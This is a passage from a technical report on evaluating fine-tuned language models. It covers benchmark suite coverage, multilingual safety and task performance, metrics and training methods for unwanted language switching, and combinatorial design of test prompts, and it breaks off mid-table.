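A fault caused by the training data should appear in every run, while one caused by underspecification may appear in one run and not the next, even with identical data. For example, a training set of skin lesion photographs may include ink marks that surgeons drew around the lesions they thought were cancerous. Any model that does as well as possible on such photographs will use the ink, and will then do worse on patients whose skin has no marks.

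The reruns in the Greek study also show this. Two of them had almost the same score, but one left out the requested answer line about three times as often as the other. So a model's score can stay the same after fine-tuning even if its other behaviour changes. The model-generated data may not be the cause of such a change, since another run on the same data might not have it.

The 2020 paper also suggests that developers can train a model to behave well on the stress tests without lowering its ordinary score. The total score may therefore change no more when a developer fixes a hidden fault than it did when the fault appeared.

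D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified evaluation, which takes the least work, can use the existing suite. It splits the items by a feature, such as language, and compares the scores. A shifted evaluation changes the whole test set systematically, for example by adding spelling mistakes. A contrastive evaluation gives the model matched versions of the same question and checks whether its answers differ when they should not.

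### The case for a narrow suite

A small, fixed suite takes little enough compute to run on every version of a model, and its scores stay comparable over time. There is also good evidence that adding benchmarks often provides little new information.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation. The score of model m on benchmark b is roughly:

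s(m, b) ≈ average(b) + u₁(m) · v₁(b) + u₂(m) · v₂(b)

The first number, u₁, tracks general ability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks tend to rise with it. The second, u₂, separates domains, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. v₁ and v₂ describe how strongly each benchmark depends on these two numbers. A few of a model's scores are enough to estimate u₁ and u₂, which then predict the rest. Predicting models' other scores from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA-D, gave a median error of 3.93 points. In a separate test on 27 newly released models, predictions based on five known scores and data from older models only had a median error of 4.83 points.

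These predictions are better evidence than the paper's other main result, that two factors explain over 90% of the variance where no scores are missing. The largest group in that analysis has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and two factors can explain much of the variation among six models whatever the benchmarks measure.

Running only part of a benchmark often works too. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that random sets of 40 tasks ranked 25 entries much as the full test did. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs came out in the same order. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examined filtered versions of coding benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Lite. Filtering changed the scores and the gaps between models, but the study could not establish that any two models had swapped places.

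English results sometimes carry over to other languages. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agent configurations over 4,500 calls. The share of tasks completed in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of the share in English.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request, such as help with weapons, generally refuses others, such as help with fraud. Testing a few kinds would therefore give a fair idea of the rest. They sent 315 requests covering 18 kinds of harm, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of commercial models. They made ten attempts per request, which produced 1.9 million responses. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that explain why results rise and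 fall together. The first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required before treating safety as one-dimensional.

The number of responses makes this result look more secure than it is. On a second dataset the ratio was only 3.31, which the paper calls borderline. The 61 configurations are also not independent, because they came from 16 base models with different sampling settings.

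### What a narrow suite leaves out

The safety study also shows that results for one language may not hold in another. Zhang and colleagues modelled the probability of a safe response as follows:

P(safe) = logistic( α · [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the request, γ is the difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that particular request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. δ differed substantially between model families, so English results are not sufficient to compare models. The Grok models complied with 22.0% of harmful requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often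 in English.

After the researchers adjusted for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the requests analysed in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were still harder to handle safely than in English. Mistranslation caused a few extreme cases, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Results in other languages are still informative. When the researchers withheld one language entirely, the model ranked a randomly chosen safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with about 94% when they withheld responses at random.

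Correlations between benchmarks are also a limited guide to the effects of fine-tuning because they come from comparing very different models, which in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data range from 1 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model and its fine-tuned copy usually have similar general ability, so they lack most of the variation that makes benchmark scores correlate. A prediction with a typical error of about four points cannot detect a three-point loss, roughly the released Greek Qwen model's loss after adjustment for missing answer lines. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running because it can show where a model fails.

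Developers who remove redundant benchmarks face the same problem. According to *InfiX-V1* (2026), developers usually inherit their benchmark suites by convention. The paper describes choosing a suite from 44 candidates, mainly by popularity, but also checking how noisy each benchmark is, how well it separates models, and whether it duplicates another. The duplication check uses correlations across models. Removing duplicates avoids counting one skill twice, but it could also remove the Spanish version of an English benchmark, which might be the only one that would reveal a loss in Spanish.

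Performance can be much worse outside English. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test in which a simulated caller speaks to a voice agent, and *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) presented a version in nine languages in December. The results below come from Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an AI-written summary in French. Six systems attempted 213 business scenarios, and their accuracy was on average 17 points lower in other languages than in English. The loss was 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and 6 in German.

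The English ranking did not hold in Japanese either. Cartesia Managed Agents scored 86% in English and ElevenAgents 79%, but in Japanese they scored 32% and 26%, behind Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (Low) at 50%. Cartesia succeeded in all nine languages on only 7% of scenarios. This figure makes it look worse than it is, because a system with an independent 75% chance of success in each language would succeed in all nine only about 7.5% of the time.

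Ray and colleagues also found losses in some languages, of 14.7 points in Korean and 8.4 in Mandarin. Both studies tested complete voice systems, so some of the loss may come from speech recognition rather than the language model. A test that translates only the conversation can also understate the loss. In *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in five Southeast Asian languages, performance generally fell further as more of the tools and background information were in the local language.

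A reduced suite may rank models correctly but not show what each one does badly. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the items of eight multilingual benchmarks into capability groups and tested whether a sample of items could reveal each model's three weakest groups. A random 10% of the items ranked the models almost as the full benchmarks did, with a correlation of 0.94, but found only 41% of the weakest groups. A more sophisticated method, tinyBenchmarks, raised the correlation to 0.96 and found 63% of the weakest groups.

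Random samples do poorly here because they contain few items from small groups. Sampling within each group raised the figure to 57%. The researchers' method, which also uses other models' results to predict the missing answers, reached 72%. They treat the full benchmark's results as the correct diagnosis, although some groups are so small that even their full scores may be unreliable. Still, finding a model's weak areas is closer to what a developer needs after fine-tuning than ranking it against other models.

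### When a narrow suite is enough

A narrow suite is enough to choose between models of very different general ability, or to detect a collapse in performance. GSM8K alone would have shown the damage to Llama 3's arithmetic after Wu and colleagues trained it on human-written Python. A narrow suite may also be enough when the product closely resembles the test, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a tool reads English support tickets and shows users only one of five department names, a set of labelled tickets that matches the real ones could cover everything that matters.

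In other cases, the suite is adequate only if each change on the developer's list would shift the total score, or a separately reported part of it, by more than that score varies between repeated runs. The phone company's suite does not meet this condition for language switching and mixed-language questions. The company can keep its 400 questions so that new scores remain comparable with old ones, and report the Spanish results separately. It should also save every answer in full so that it can later run a language check on the answers from before and after training.

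## Measuring language switching

The phone company can check the language of its saved answers without rerunning either model, but the score depends heavily on what the company counts as a fault. In the invented example below, the same five answers score anywhere from 20% to 83%.

### Deciding which language is right

A model should answer in the language of the prompt unless the prompt asks for another, for example with "Reply in Turkish". The Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024, tests both cases in 15 languages. It has 2,600 prompts written in the language the answer should use, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language.

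Prompts that mix languages are harder because users rarely state which language they want. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, and found that only 45 specified the language of the answer. They then wrote test prompts, asked native speakers of both languages which language they would expect the answer to be in, and kept the prompts on which at least two annotators agreed. When a sentence contained a few foreign words, annotators expected the language that supplied the grammar. When the instruction and the accompanying text were in different languages, the expected language depended on the task. Annotators expected questions about the text to be answered in the language of the instruction, but edited text to stay in its original language.

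This rule doesn't settle every case. Annotators often disagreed about requests such as "write an essay" because the language of the word "essay" mattered to them, so the researchers reworded these prompts as questions. A company's real messages will include similar cases, and the scorer should accept more than one language for those.

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule. It combined English instructions with exam questions in other languages and accepted only answers in the language of the question. By that rule, Qwen3 32B used the right language 8.35% of the time, compared with 45.17% when the instructions were in the same language as the question. The annotators in the Korean study might have accepted many of the English answers.

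A customer may also write in plain English but leave hints of another language, such as a Spanish name, an address in Madrid or a typical learner's mistake. The reply should normally be in English, since the customer chose it. The closest evidence is from the Korean study, which included English questions containing a Korean phrase. GPT-5.1 answered these in English only 24.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 21.7%. When the phrase was Chinese, GPT-5.1 answered in English 8.8% of the time. All five models tested used the right language almost every time when the prompt named it, so inability to write it doesn't explain the errors. They were more likely to answer in Korean if more of the prompt's letters were Korean, or if its last word was Korean.

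These figures may not apply to a name or an address, which is a weaker hint than a foreign phrase. The company can test this by sending each English question with and without the name or address and comparing how often the model replies in another language.

### Choosing a unit and a formula

The most lenient measures score the answer as a whole. Oh and colleagues split each answer into sentences, identify the language of each sentence, and use the majority language, so an answer with one stray sentence in another language still passes.

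The Language Confusion Benchmark is stricter. Its line-level pass rate (LPR) requires every line to be in the right language:

LPR = answers with no wrong-language line / all answers

The word-level pass rate (WPR) then looks for single foreign words, but only in answers that passed the line check, since a line in the wrong language would nearly always fail the word check too:

WPR = answers with no wrong-language line or word / answers with no wrong-language line

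The benchmark combines the two into a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts entirely in English and the other entirely in Arabic. Its WPR is 100%, but its LPR is 1% and its LCPR is 2%.

Single foreign words are hard to detect automatically. For languages written in a non-Latin script, the benchmark searches for lower-case words from an English dictionary. For languages written in Latin script, it searches only for characters from other scripts, so an otherwise Spanish answer that contains the word "refund" passes.

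The letter count that Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied to reasoning traces can be written as:

g = Greek letters / (Greek letters + Latin letters)

This takes almost no computation, but it requires languages with different scripts, so it can't separate Spanish from English. With the study's threshold of 0.9, it can also miss an English sentence in the middle of a long Greek trace. The study's switch rate, which relies on hand-labelled sentences, catches those:

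switches per 100 sentences = 100 × (changes of language between neighbouring sentences) / (number of sentences)

### Five answers scored eight ways

Suppose the phone company asks a model five questions in Greek. To keep the arithmetic simple, every sentence in the answers is on its own line and has ten words of equal length.

| Answer | Sentences | Part in English | Greek share of letters | Switches |
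|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | none | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 4 | all of it | 0.00 | 0 |
| C | 4 | third sentence | 0.75 | 2 |
| D | 4 | one word | 0.975 | 0 |
| E | 20 | eleventh sentence | 0.95 | 2 |

The measures give very different results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mostly in Greek | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Line-level pass rate | 2 of 5 (A and D) | 40% |
| Lines in Greek | 30 of 36 | 83% |
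| Word-level pass rate | 1 of 2 (A, out of A and D) | 50% |
| Harmonic mean of the two pass rates | 2 × 40 × 50 / 90 | 44% |
| Answers with no English at all | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Answers with g of at least 0.9 | 3 of 5 (A, D and E) | 60% |
| Switches per 100 sentences | 4 in 36 | 11.1 |

Answers C and E each contain one English sentence, but only C fails the letter test, because E is long enough that the sentence makes up a small share of its letters. Answer B is the least useful to a Greek reader but does not add to the switch rate. If the model had written all five answers in English, the switch rate would have been zero.

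The word-level rate can also fall when a model improves. Suppose that after training, answer C contains a single English word instead of an English sentence. LPR rises from 40% to 60%, but WPR falls from 50% to 33%, because C is now included in the word check and fails it. A developer should therefore report both rates with the number of answers used to calculate each.

Averages over lines or words measure how much text is affected, while pass rates measure how many users see a fault. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports token, line and whole-response averages. In *TLPO* (Choo, Lee et al., 2026), 99.92% of the words from four untrained models passed the check, but 3.32% of their responses contained at least one fault.

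### Short text, names and code

Language identifiers make more mistakes on short text. Marchisio and colleagues apply the benchmark's identifier, fastText, only to lines of more than four words, so "No problem at all" goes unchecked. They also removed prompts that call for a single phrase, a list, code or formulas, so a good score is little evidence of how a model handles such answers.

Names cause false alarms, so the benchmark ignores capitalised English words, and its creators removed questions about Western brands and places. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists other legitimate mixtures, such as program code with Chinese comments, product names like "iPhone", and a language lesson that quotes the phrase it explains. A model may also introduce an edited Korean letter with "Here is the revised draft:". Oh and colleagues used GPT-4o to separate such remarks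 from the text, and a manual check of 652 answers found five errors.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that 77.4% of QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese maths prompts mixed languages, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem. Some switches in the reasoning traces were stock phrases such as "Final answer:", while others came when the model got stuck and changed language altogether. These types could affect a reader quite differently, so it is worth sorting a sample of switches by type.

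The pass rate also depends on answer length. If each line independently has a 1% chance of being in the wrong language, a five-line answer passes 95% of the time and a twenty-line answer 82%. Fine-tuning that shortens answers can therefore raise the pass rate without making any line more likely to be in the right language. The benchmark limits answers to 100 tokens, which reduces this effect but means any later switch goes undetected.

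### Whether English words count

Speakers of many languages use English abbreviations and technical terms, so a checker that flags all English will flag normal writing. Choo and colleagues scored the same four models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese under two rules. When they allowed English, 96.68% of responses passed, compared with 63.27% when they treated any English as a fault.

The choice of rule can reverse the apparent effect of training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the pass rate rose to 99.14% under the lenient rule and fell to 47.20% under the strict one. Both figures appear to come from the same fine-tuned models, since the accuracy scores are identical in both sets of results. A developer could call the training a success or a failure depending on the rule, so it should write down which English words it accepts before it sees any scores.

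### Temperature and sample size

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable one. In the 2024 study, the WPR of Cohere's Command R model fell from 97.2% at temperature zero to 86.5% at temperature one. In Japanese, it fell from 96.9% to 74.5%.

The likely reason is that switches tend to occur where several next tokens are plausible. In a small sample of 15 Chinese answers, Marchisio and colleagues found an average of 3.56 candidate tokens at the points where English appeared and 1.61 elsewhere. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the problem, because the most probable token can itself be in the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues found this at 57% of the points they examined where Qwen3 8B might switch. A before-and-after comparison should use the product's temperature for both models.

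Detecting rare faults also requires many answers. On a translation test from October 2025, 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's responses contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters, and 0.67% contained stray Latin letters. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 2.27% and 5.07%. If the true rate is 0.5%, a set of 200 answers has about a 37% chance of containing no faults.

### What the benchmark found in 2024

The models in the original study are now several generations old, but their results show how strongly training can affect language choice. When models were supposed to answer in the prompt's language, Llama 3 70B Instruct had an average LPR of 46.0%, compared with 99.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. Its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 99.0%. Scores were lower when the prompt explicitly requested another language, at 30.3% for Llama 3, 81.4% for Llama 3.1 and 90.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

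Llama's problem came from instruction tuning. On six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, Llama 2 70B's LPR fell from 98.5% in the base version to 6.0% in the instruction-tuned version, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 94.7% to 12.1%. But instruction tuning raised Command R's score from 85.9% to 99.6%.

Marchisio and colleagues suspected that Llama's tuning data had been too English, and they tested the idea on the base version of Command R.

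| Version | LPR, answer in the prompt's language, % | LPR, explicit request for another language, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuned on English examples | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Then preference-tuned on English | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 90% English, 10% other languages | 98.3 | 78.2 |
| Then preference-tuned on half English, half other languages | 98.9 | 89.4 |

Fine-tuning only on English examples made the model worse at replying in the user's language, but much better at following English requests to reply in another language. A team that tested only explicit requests would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline. Making one tenth of the examples non-English was enough to prevent the decline.

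Models no longer always default to English. Oh and colleagues compared base models from two families with versions trained to follow instructions and preferences. On prompts that mixed Korean and English, the trained versions were more likely to answer in Korean when the user would have expected English. A test that checks only for unwanted English would miss this fault.

### Training one token at a time

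A switch often begins with a single token. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) took answers in which Llama 3 8B had switched language and replaced the first wrong token with the one predicted by a multilingual version of the same model. This raised the average LPR from 36.5% to 68.9%.

Token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), the method that Choo and colleagues propose, trains the model at exactly those points. The model writes an answer, and a script finds the first token in the wrong language. The method then takes the 16 most probable tokens for that position and extends each by three more tokens, enough to see which characters they form. Each candidate i gets a reward Rᵢ depending on whether it leads to the wrong language, and training adjusts its probability pᵢ in proportion to

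Aᵢ = pᵢ (Rᵢ − μ) / Z

where μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the values so that their sizes add up to 1. Suppose there are three candidates. A wrong-language token has probability 0.5 and reward 0, and two acceptable tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and reward 1. The values are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The wrong token becomes less likely, while the acceptable ones receive support in the same 3:1 ratio as their original probabilities. This helps preserve the model's preferences among acceptable words.

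The researchers compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and two forms of preference tuning, DPO and ORPO. The table shows averages over four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and four languages. Accuracy is the mean of ten scores on standard tests, including maths and science questions.

| Training | Clean responses, English allowed, % | Accuracy, % | Clean responses, English counted as a fault, % | Accuracy, % |
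|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68 | 58.35 | 63.27 | 58.24 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.14 | 50.71 | 47.20 | 50.71 |
| DPO | 98.31 | 55.94 | 72.73 | 54.60 |
| ORPO | 97.27 | 55.12 | 69.75 | 54.61 |
| TLPO | 99.19 | 58.08 | 77.59 | 56.17 |

With English allowed, TLPO removed about three quarters of the faulty responses and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning removed almost as many but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, so TLPO's advantage is mostly that it preserves accuracy. Using TLPO to suppress English altogether lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. The researchers also tried GRPO with a reward for clean answers but left out the results because the answers kept getting shorter.

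### Training on internal language features

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, also change ordinary fine-tuning, but they look inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features. Some of these features respond almost entirely to one language. Just before a model slipped into Chinese, its Chinese feature grew stronger. The method therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

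penalty = Σ max(0, f(x) − α)

The sum covers the features of the unwanted language. For each feature, f(x) is its strength at a given point in the text, and α is its average strength in text of the language being written. The penalty applies only when a feature is unusually strong.

The researchers tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters, three unwanted languages and two dataset sizes, which gives 30 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. In 23 of them, the share of answers with any character from the unwanted language fell by more than half. Such answers were rare to begin with, so most drops were under one percentage point. The largest was from 3.45% to 0.73%, for unwanted Korean in Gemma 2 2B. GRPO with a language reward was less reliable, and in one case unwanted Korean in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.37% to 0.95%.

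The effect on ordinary benchmarks was mixed. With the smaller Chinese dataset, unwanted Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.48% to 0.32%, while MMLU rose by 3.1 points and the logic test LogiQA fell by 2.3. In Qwen3 8B, unwanted Chinese fell from 0.83% to 0.62%, while the HumanEval programming score rose by 2.4 points and HellaSwag fell by 2.9. Benchmark changes of this size could easily be run-to-run noise, so they are weak evidence that the method improves or damages other abilities.

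### Training only the last layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Tamo and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B favoured English in most of its layers and moved towards the language of the answer only near the end, so they trained just the last two layers, about 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 business exam questions in five languages, with reasoning in the language of the question.

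The table shows the results for prompts with English instructions and questions in another language. The exam questions come from subjects outside the training set.

| Test | Right language before → after, % | Task score before → after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 8.35 → 99.62 | 60.51 → 74.44 |
| Maths problems (MGSM) | 6.80 → 98.60 | 57.00 → 84.60 |
| Finding answers in a text (XQuAD) | 11.01 → 100.00 | 52.65 → 53.53 |

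Training the whole model gave similar results, with a somewhat higher score on the exam questions (78.84%). On the same questions, the method raised the older BLOOM 7.1B's rate of using the right language from 29.49% to 98.66%, but its task score fell from 22.31% to 21.14%. Some of Qwen's gain may also come from learning how to present an answer, since the training examples included worked reasoning.

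### Reducing switching without changing the weights

A developer can also intervene while the model writes. Zhang and colleagues' gate is a small network that predicts which scripts are acceptable for the next token and blocks Chinese, Japanese or Latin tokens when they don't fit. On a translation test with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it lowered the share of responses containing stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%, and the researchers report no loss of task performance. The gate works by script, so it couldn't stop a Spanish answer from drifting into English. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) describes an alternative that shifts the model's internal activations towards the chosen language.

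Stating the language rule in the prompt takes the least effort, but the results vary widely. For English questions with Korean phrases, Oh and colleagues told models to answer in the language that supplied the grammar. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 21.7% to 96.5%, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 75.2% to 26.0%. Preference tuning on 1,079 examples raised the open model OLMo 3.1's score from 57.4% to 66.3%. It also raised the score on English questions with Chinese phrases, which were not in the training data, from 32.5% to 49.1%, but lowered the score on English instructions with Korean text from 47.9% to 43.8%.

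### Common mistakes

A change of language can be mistaken for a loss of knowledge. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes training that used only English examples and was meant to make models forget certain facts. Afterwards, Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Scores based on matching a reference answer fell to zero in the other languages, which looked like successful forgetting. A developer who sees accuracy collapse in one language should check what language the answers are in before concluding that the model has lost knowledge.

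Reporting the language score alone is the opposite mistake. When Tamo and colleagues trained randomly chosen layers of Qwen3 32B as a comparison, the model used the right language for 98.30% of the exam questions with English instructions but answered only 1.67% of them correctly. Counting how many answers are both correct and in the right language, and how many fail on one or both, reveals either problem.

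Scores from different studies may not be comparable even when they share a name. In the 2024 benchmark, WPR is a share of answers, but Choo and colleagues use it for a share of words. A word-level score of 99% could mean that one answer in a hundred has a fault, or that nearly every long answer does.

The most serious mistake may be to reward a model that can no longer switch languages when asked. The Greek-only Qwen model that did not reason in English when instructed to had the highest language fidelity of any model Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained, at 98.7%. A developer who ranked models by that score would have released it instead of its repaired successor. A model stuck in the target language could also pass the tests of both newer methods. The explicit requests used to test TLPO ask for the language the model was trained towards, and none of the prompts used to test the last-layer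 method asks for a language other than that of the question. For each language it supports, the phone company needs prompts that ask for a different one, with a separate score for each direction.

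## Building an evaluation set for variation that cannot be listed in full

The phone company's 400 questions are correctly spelt single messages, and none mixes Spanish and English. The company needs new prompts to test what its customers really write. Nobody can list every message a customer might send, but the company can list the main ways messages differ (the axes), pick a few values for each, and write prompts for some of the combinations. The table shows six invented axes for the company. Everything the last column doesn't mention, such as the refund period, should stay the same.

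| Axis | Values | What should change in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Language (8) | English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, four mixtures of Spanish and English | Its language |
| Spelling (3) | Correct, a few typing errors, no accents or punctuation | Nothing |
| Tone (4) | Neutral, formal, friendly, angry | Its tone, with an apology to an angry customer |
| Place in the conversation (3) | First, fifth or fifteenth message | It uses details the customer has already given |
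| Length (3) | One line, a paragraph, a paragraph with a pasted email | Nothing, if the request is the same |
| Channel (6) | Web chat, app, email, text message, social media, public forum | Its layout, and no account details in public |

### Choosing the axes

Real messages are the best place to start. Reading a random sample of 200 from a month of traffic would suggest most of the axes in the table. Complaints about earlier models can suggest others. For example, if users complained that the last model tended to forget order numbers late in a chat, position in the conversation should be one of the axes.

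Features that never vary in the training data can suggest axes that neither of these would. If every training question is a single polite message, the company should test angry messages and long conversations. It should also add axes on which it expects a gain. For example, if the larger model copes well with bad spelling, the fine-tuned model may have gained some of that ability.

The values chosen for each axis matter more than the number of axes. "Mixed language", for instance, is too broad to be a single value. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on reading, general knowledge and simple inference. When they replaced nouns in English questions with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones, every model's accuracy fell. With Arabic nouns, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 59% to 48%. Putting English nouns in questions written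 in another language often raised accuracy, and Mistral 7B's rose from 35% to 48% on Arabic questions. If the phone company pooled its results for the two kinds of mixture, a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

The script a question is written in can also affect a model's score. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* describes 1,000 difficult factual questions that a model rewrote in 16 mixed-language variants. Scores fell by about 11% on average across eleven models. GPT-OSS 20B scored 22.3 on the English originals, 17.7 on a Bengali–English mixture in Bengali script, and 11.8 on the same mixture in Latin letters, which many people use to type it. GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both scripts.

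The same study measures how densely a sentence mixes languages:

switch-point fraction = changes of language between neighbouring words / (number of words − 1)

"Mi order todavía no llega, can you check?" changes language at three of the seven gaps between its eight words, so its fraction is 3/7, or 0.43. The study's Spanish–English questions averaged between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the instructions for mixing. The phone company could define its four mixtures by pairing each language that can supply the grammar with both light and dense switching.

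### Deciding what should stay the same

The distinction between replies that should stay the same and replies that should change comes from CheckList, a testing method that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, while a directional test makes a change whose effect is known in advance. Neither needs a reference answer, because each compares two outputs of the same model.

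Ribeiro and colleagues used two kinds of CheckList test on commercial services that rate whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another should not alter the rating of a tweet about an airline, but it changed Google's rating in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive, but Google's rating became more positive in 34.6% of cases. CheckList also includes simple tests with known answers. A version of the language model BERT was 91.1% accurate at recognising duplicate questions, yet it failed 98% of tests with pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?"

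Those services return a label or a number, while a support model writes a whole reply, so the company has to set an expectation for each property of the reply separately. If a customer repeats an English question in Spanish, the refund period should stay the same and the language should change. Replies may also vary between runs, so the company should first send the same prompt repeatedly. If the stated refund period differs in 3% of those repeats, only a higher rate in Spanish is evidence of a problem with how the model handles Spanish.

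Invariance tests can reveal faults that accuracy does not show. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compared successive versions of small text classifiers. After retraining, one classifier's accuracy at identifying how two sentences relate rose from 46.5% to 72.6%. The researchers then inserted extra spaces into examples that both versions had classified correctly. The old version gave the same answer for 69.1% of these examples, and the new one for only 44.7%.

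Some of that fall may arise because invariance tests make a model look very stable if it favours one label whatever the input. The task has three possible labels, so the old version was not far above guessing. A support model that always answers "14 days" would pass every invariance test on refund periods, so the company should report correctness alongside stability.

For some properties, nobody has settled how a model should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyses 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages in which users gave the company's model Claude a subjective task. An automated tool labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, Claude expressed in each conversation. After adjustment for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards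 rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of it. Anthropic does not know how much of this difference is desirable, because conversational norms also differ between languages.

The four dimensions in the analysis account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after those adjustments. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as those being judged. Anthropic checked the labels on 800 translated conversations but could not rule out some bias between languages. The phone company can record warmth without counting either result as a failure, though a large shift after fine-tuning would still be worth investigating.

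### Combining the axes

The six axes give 8 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 5,184 combinations. Applying all of them to twenty customer questions would take more than 100,000 prompts. Pairwise testing needs far fewer, because it requires only that every value of each axis appear at least once with every value of every other axis. Software testers call a set of tests with this property a covering array.

The two largest axes determine the minimum number of prompts. Eight languages and six channels form 48 pairs, and each prompt can cover only one, so the company needs at least 48 prompts. For these six axes, 48 are also enough, because the company can write one prompt for each pair of language and channel and distribute the other values so that all 293 pairs appear. A seventh axis with three values would triple the number of full combinations but leave the minimum at 48.

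Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that the set includes any particular combination of three values. Suppose the model fails only on angry text messages in lightly mixed Spanish. The set contains only one text message in that mixture, and it can have only one of the four tones, so the set may miss this failure. The six axes have 1,641 combinations of three values, and 48 prompts can include at most 960 of them. Covering them all would take at least 192 prompts.

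Testing a pair of values with a single prompt can also miss a fault. If the pair makes the model reply in the wrong language one time in five, one attempt will miss the fault 80% of the time.

In ordinary software, most faults involve few conditions. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, about 40% of failures came from a single value and another 30% from two values interacting. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. NIST, the US standards agency, reached a similar conclusion from studies between 1999 and 2004. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* advises testing combinations of four to six values and calls the result "effectively exhaustive".

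That phrase does not apply to language models. A software value such as "altitude = 0" always means the same input, but "lightly mixed Spanish" describes an unlimited number of sentences, and a model may handle one and fail on another.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured what partial testing misses in models that answer questions about photographs. Wan and Wang altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which made 400 combinations of an altered photograph with an altered question. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and after each alteration on its own. Qwen2.5-VL answered 28.7% of these questions wrongly under at least one combination, and Qwen3-VL 25.8%, although only about one test in 200 failed.

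Those failures were concentrated on particular questions. About a quarter of the questions had at least one failure, and those averaged six or seven failures each across their 400 combinations. If failures had been equally likely everywhere, more than 80% of the questions would have had at least one. A model that passes one angry, misspelt question about refunds may therefore fail another with the same tone and spelling. The phone company should repeat its 48 combinations with several customer questions.

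Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test. The table shows the share of the vulnerable questions that each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL, % | Qwen3-VL, % |
|---|---|---|
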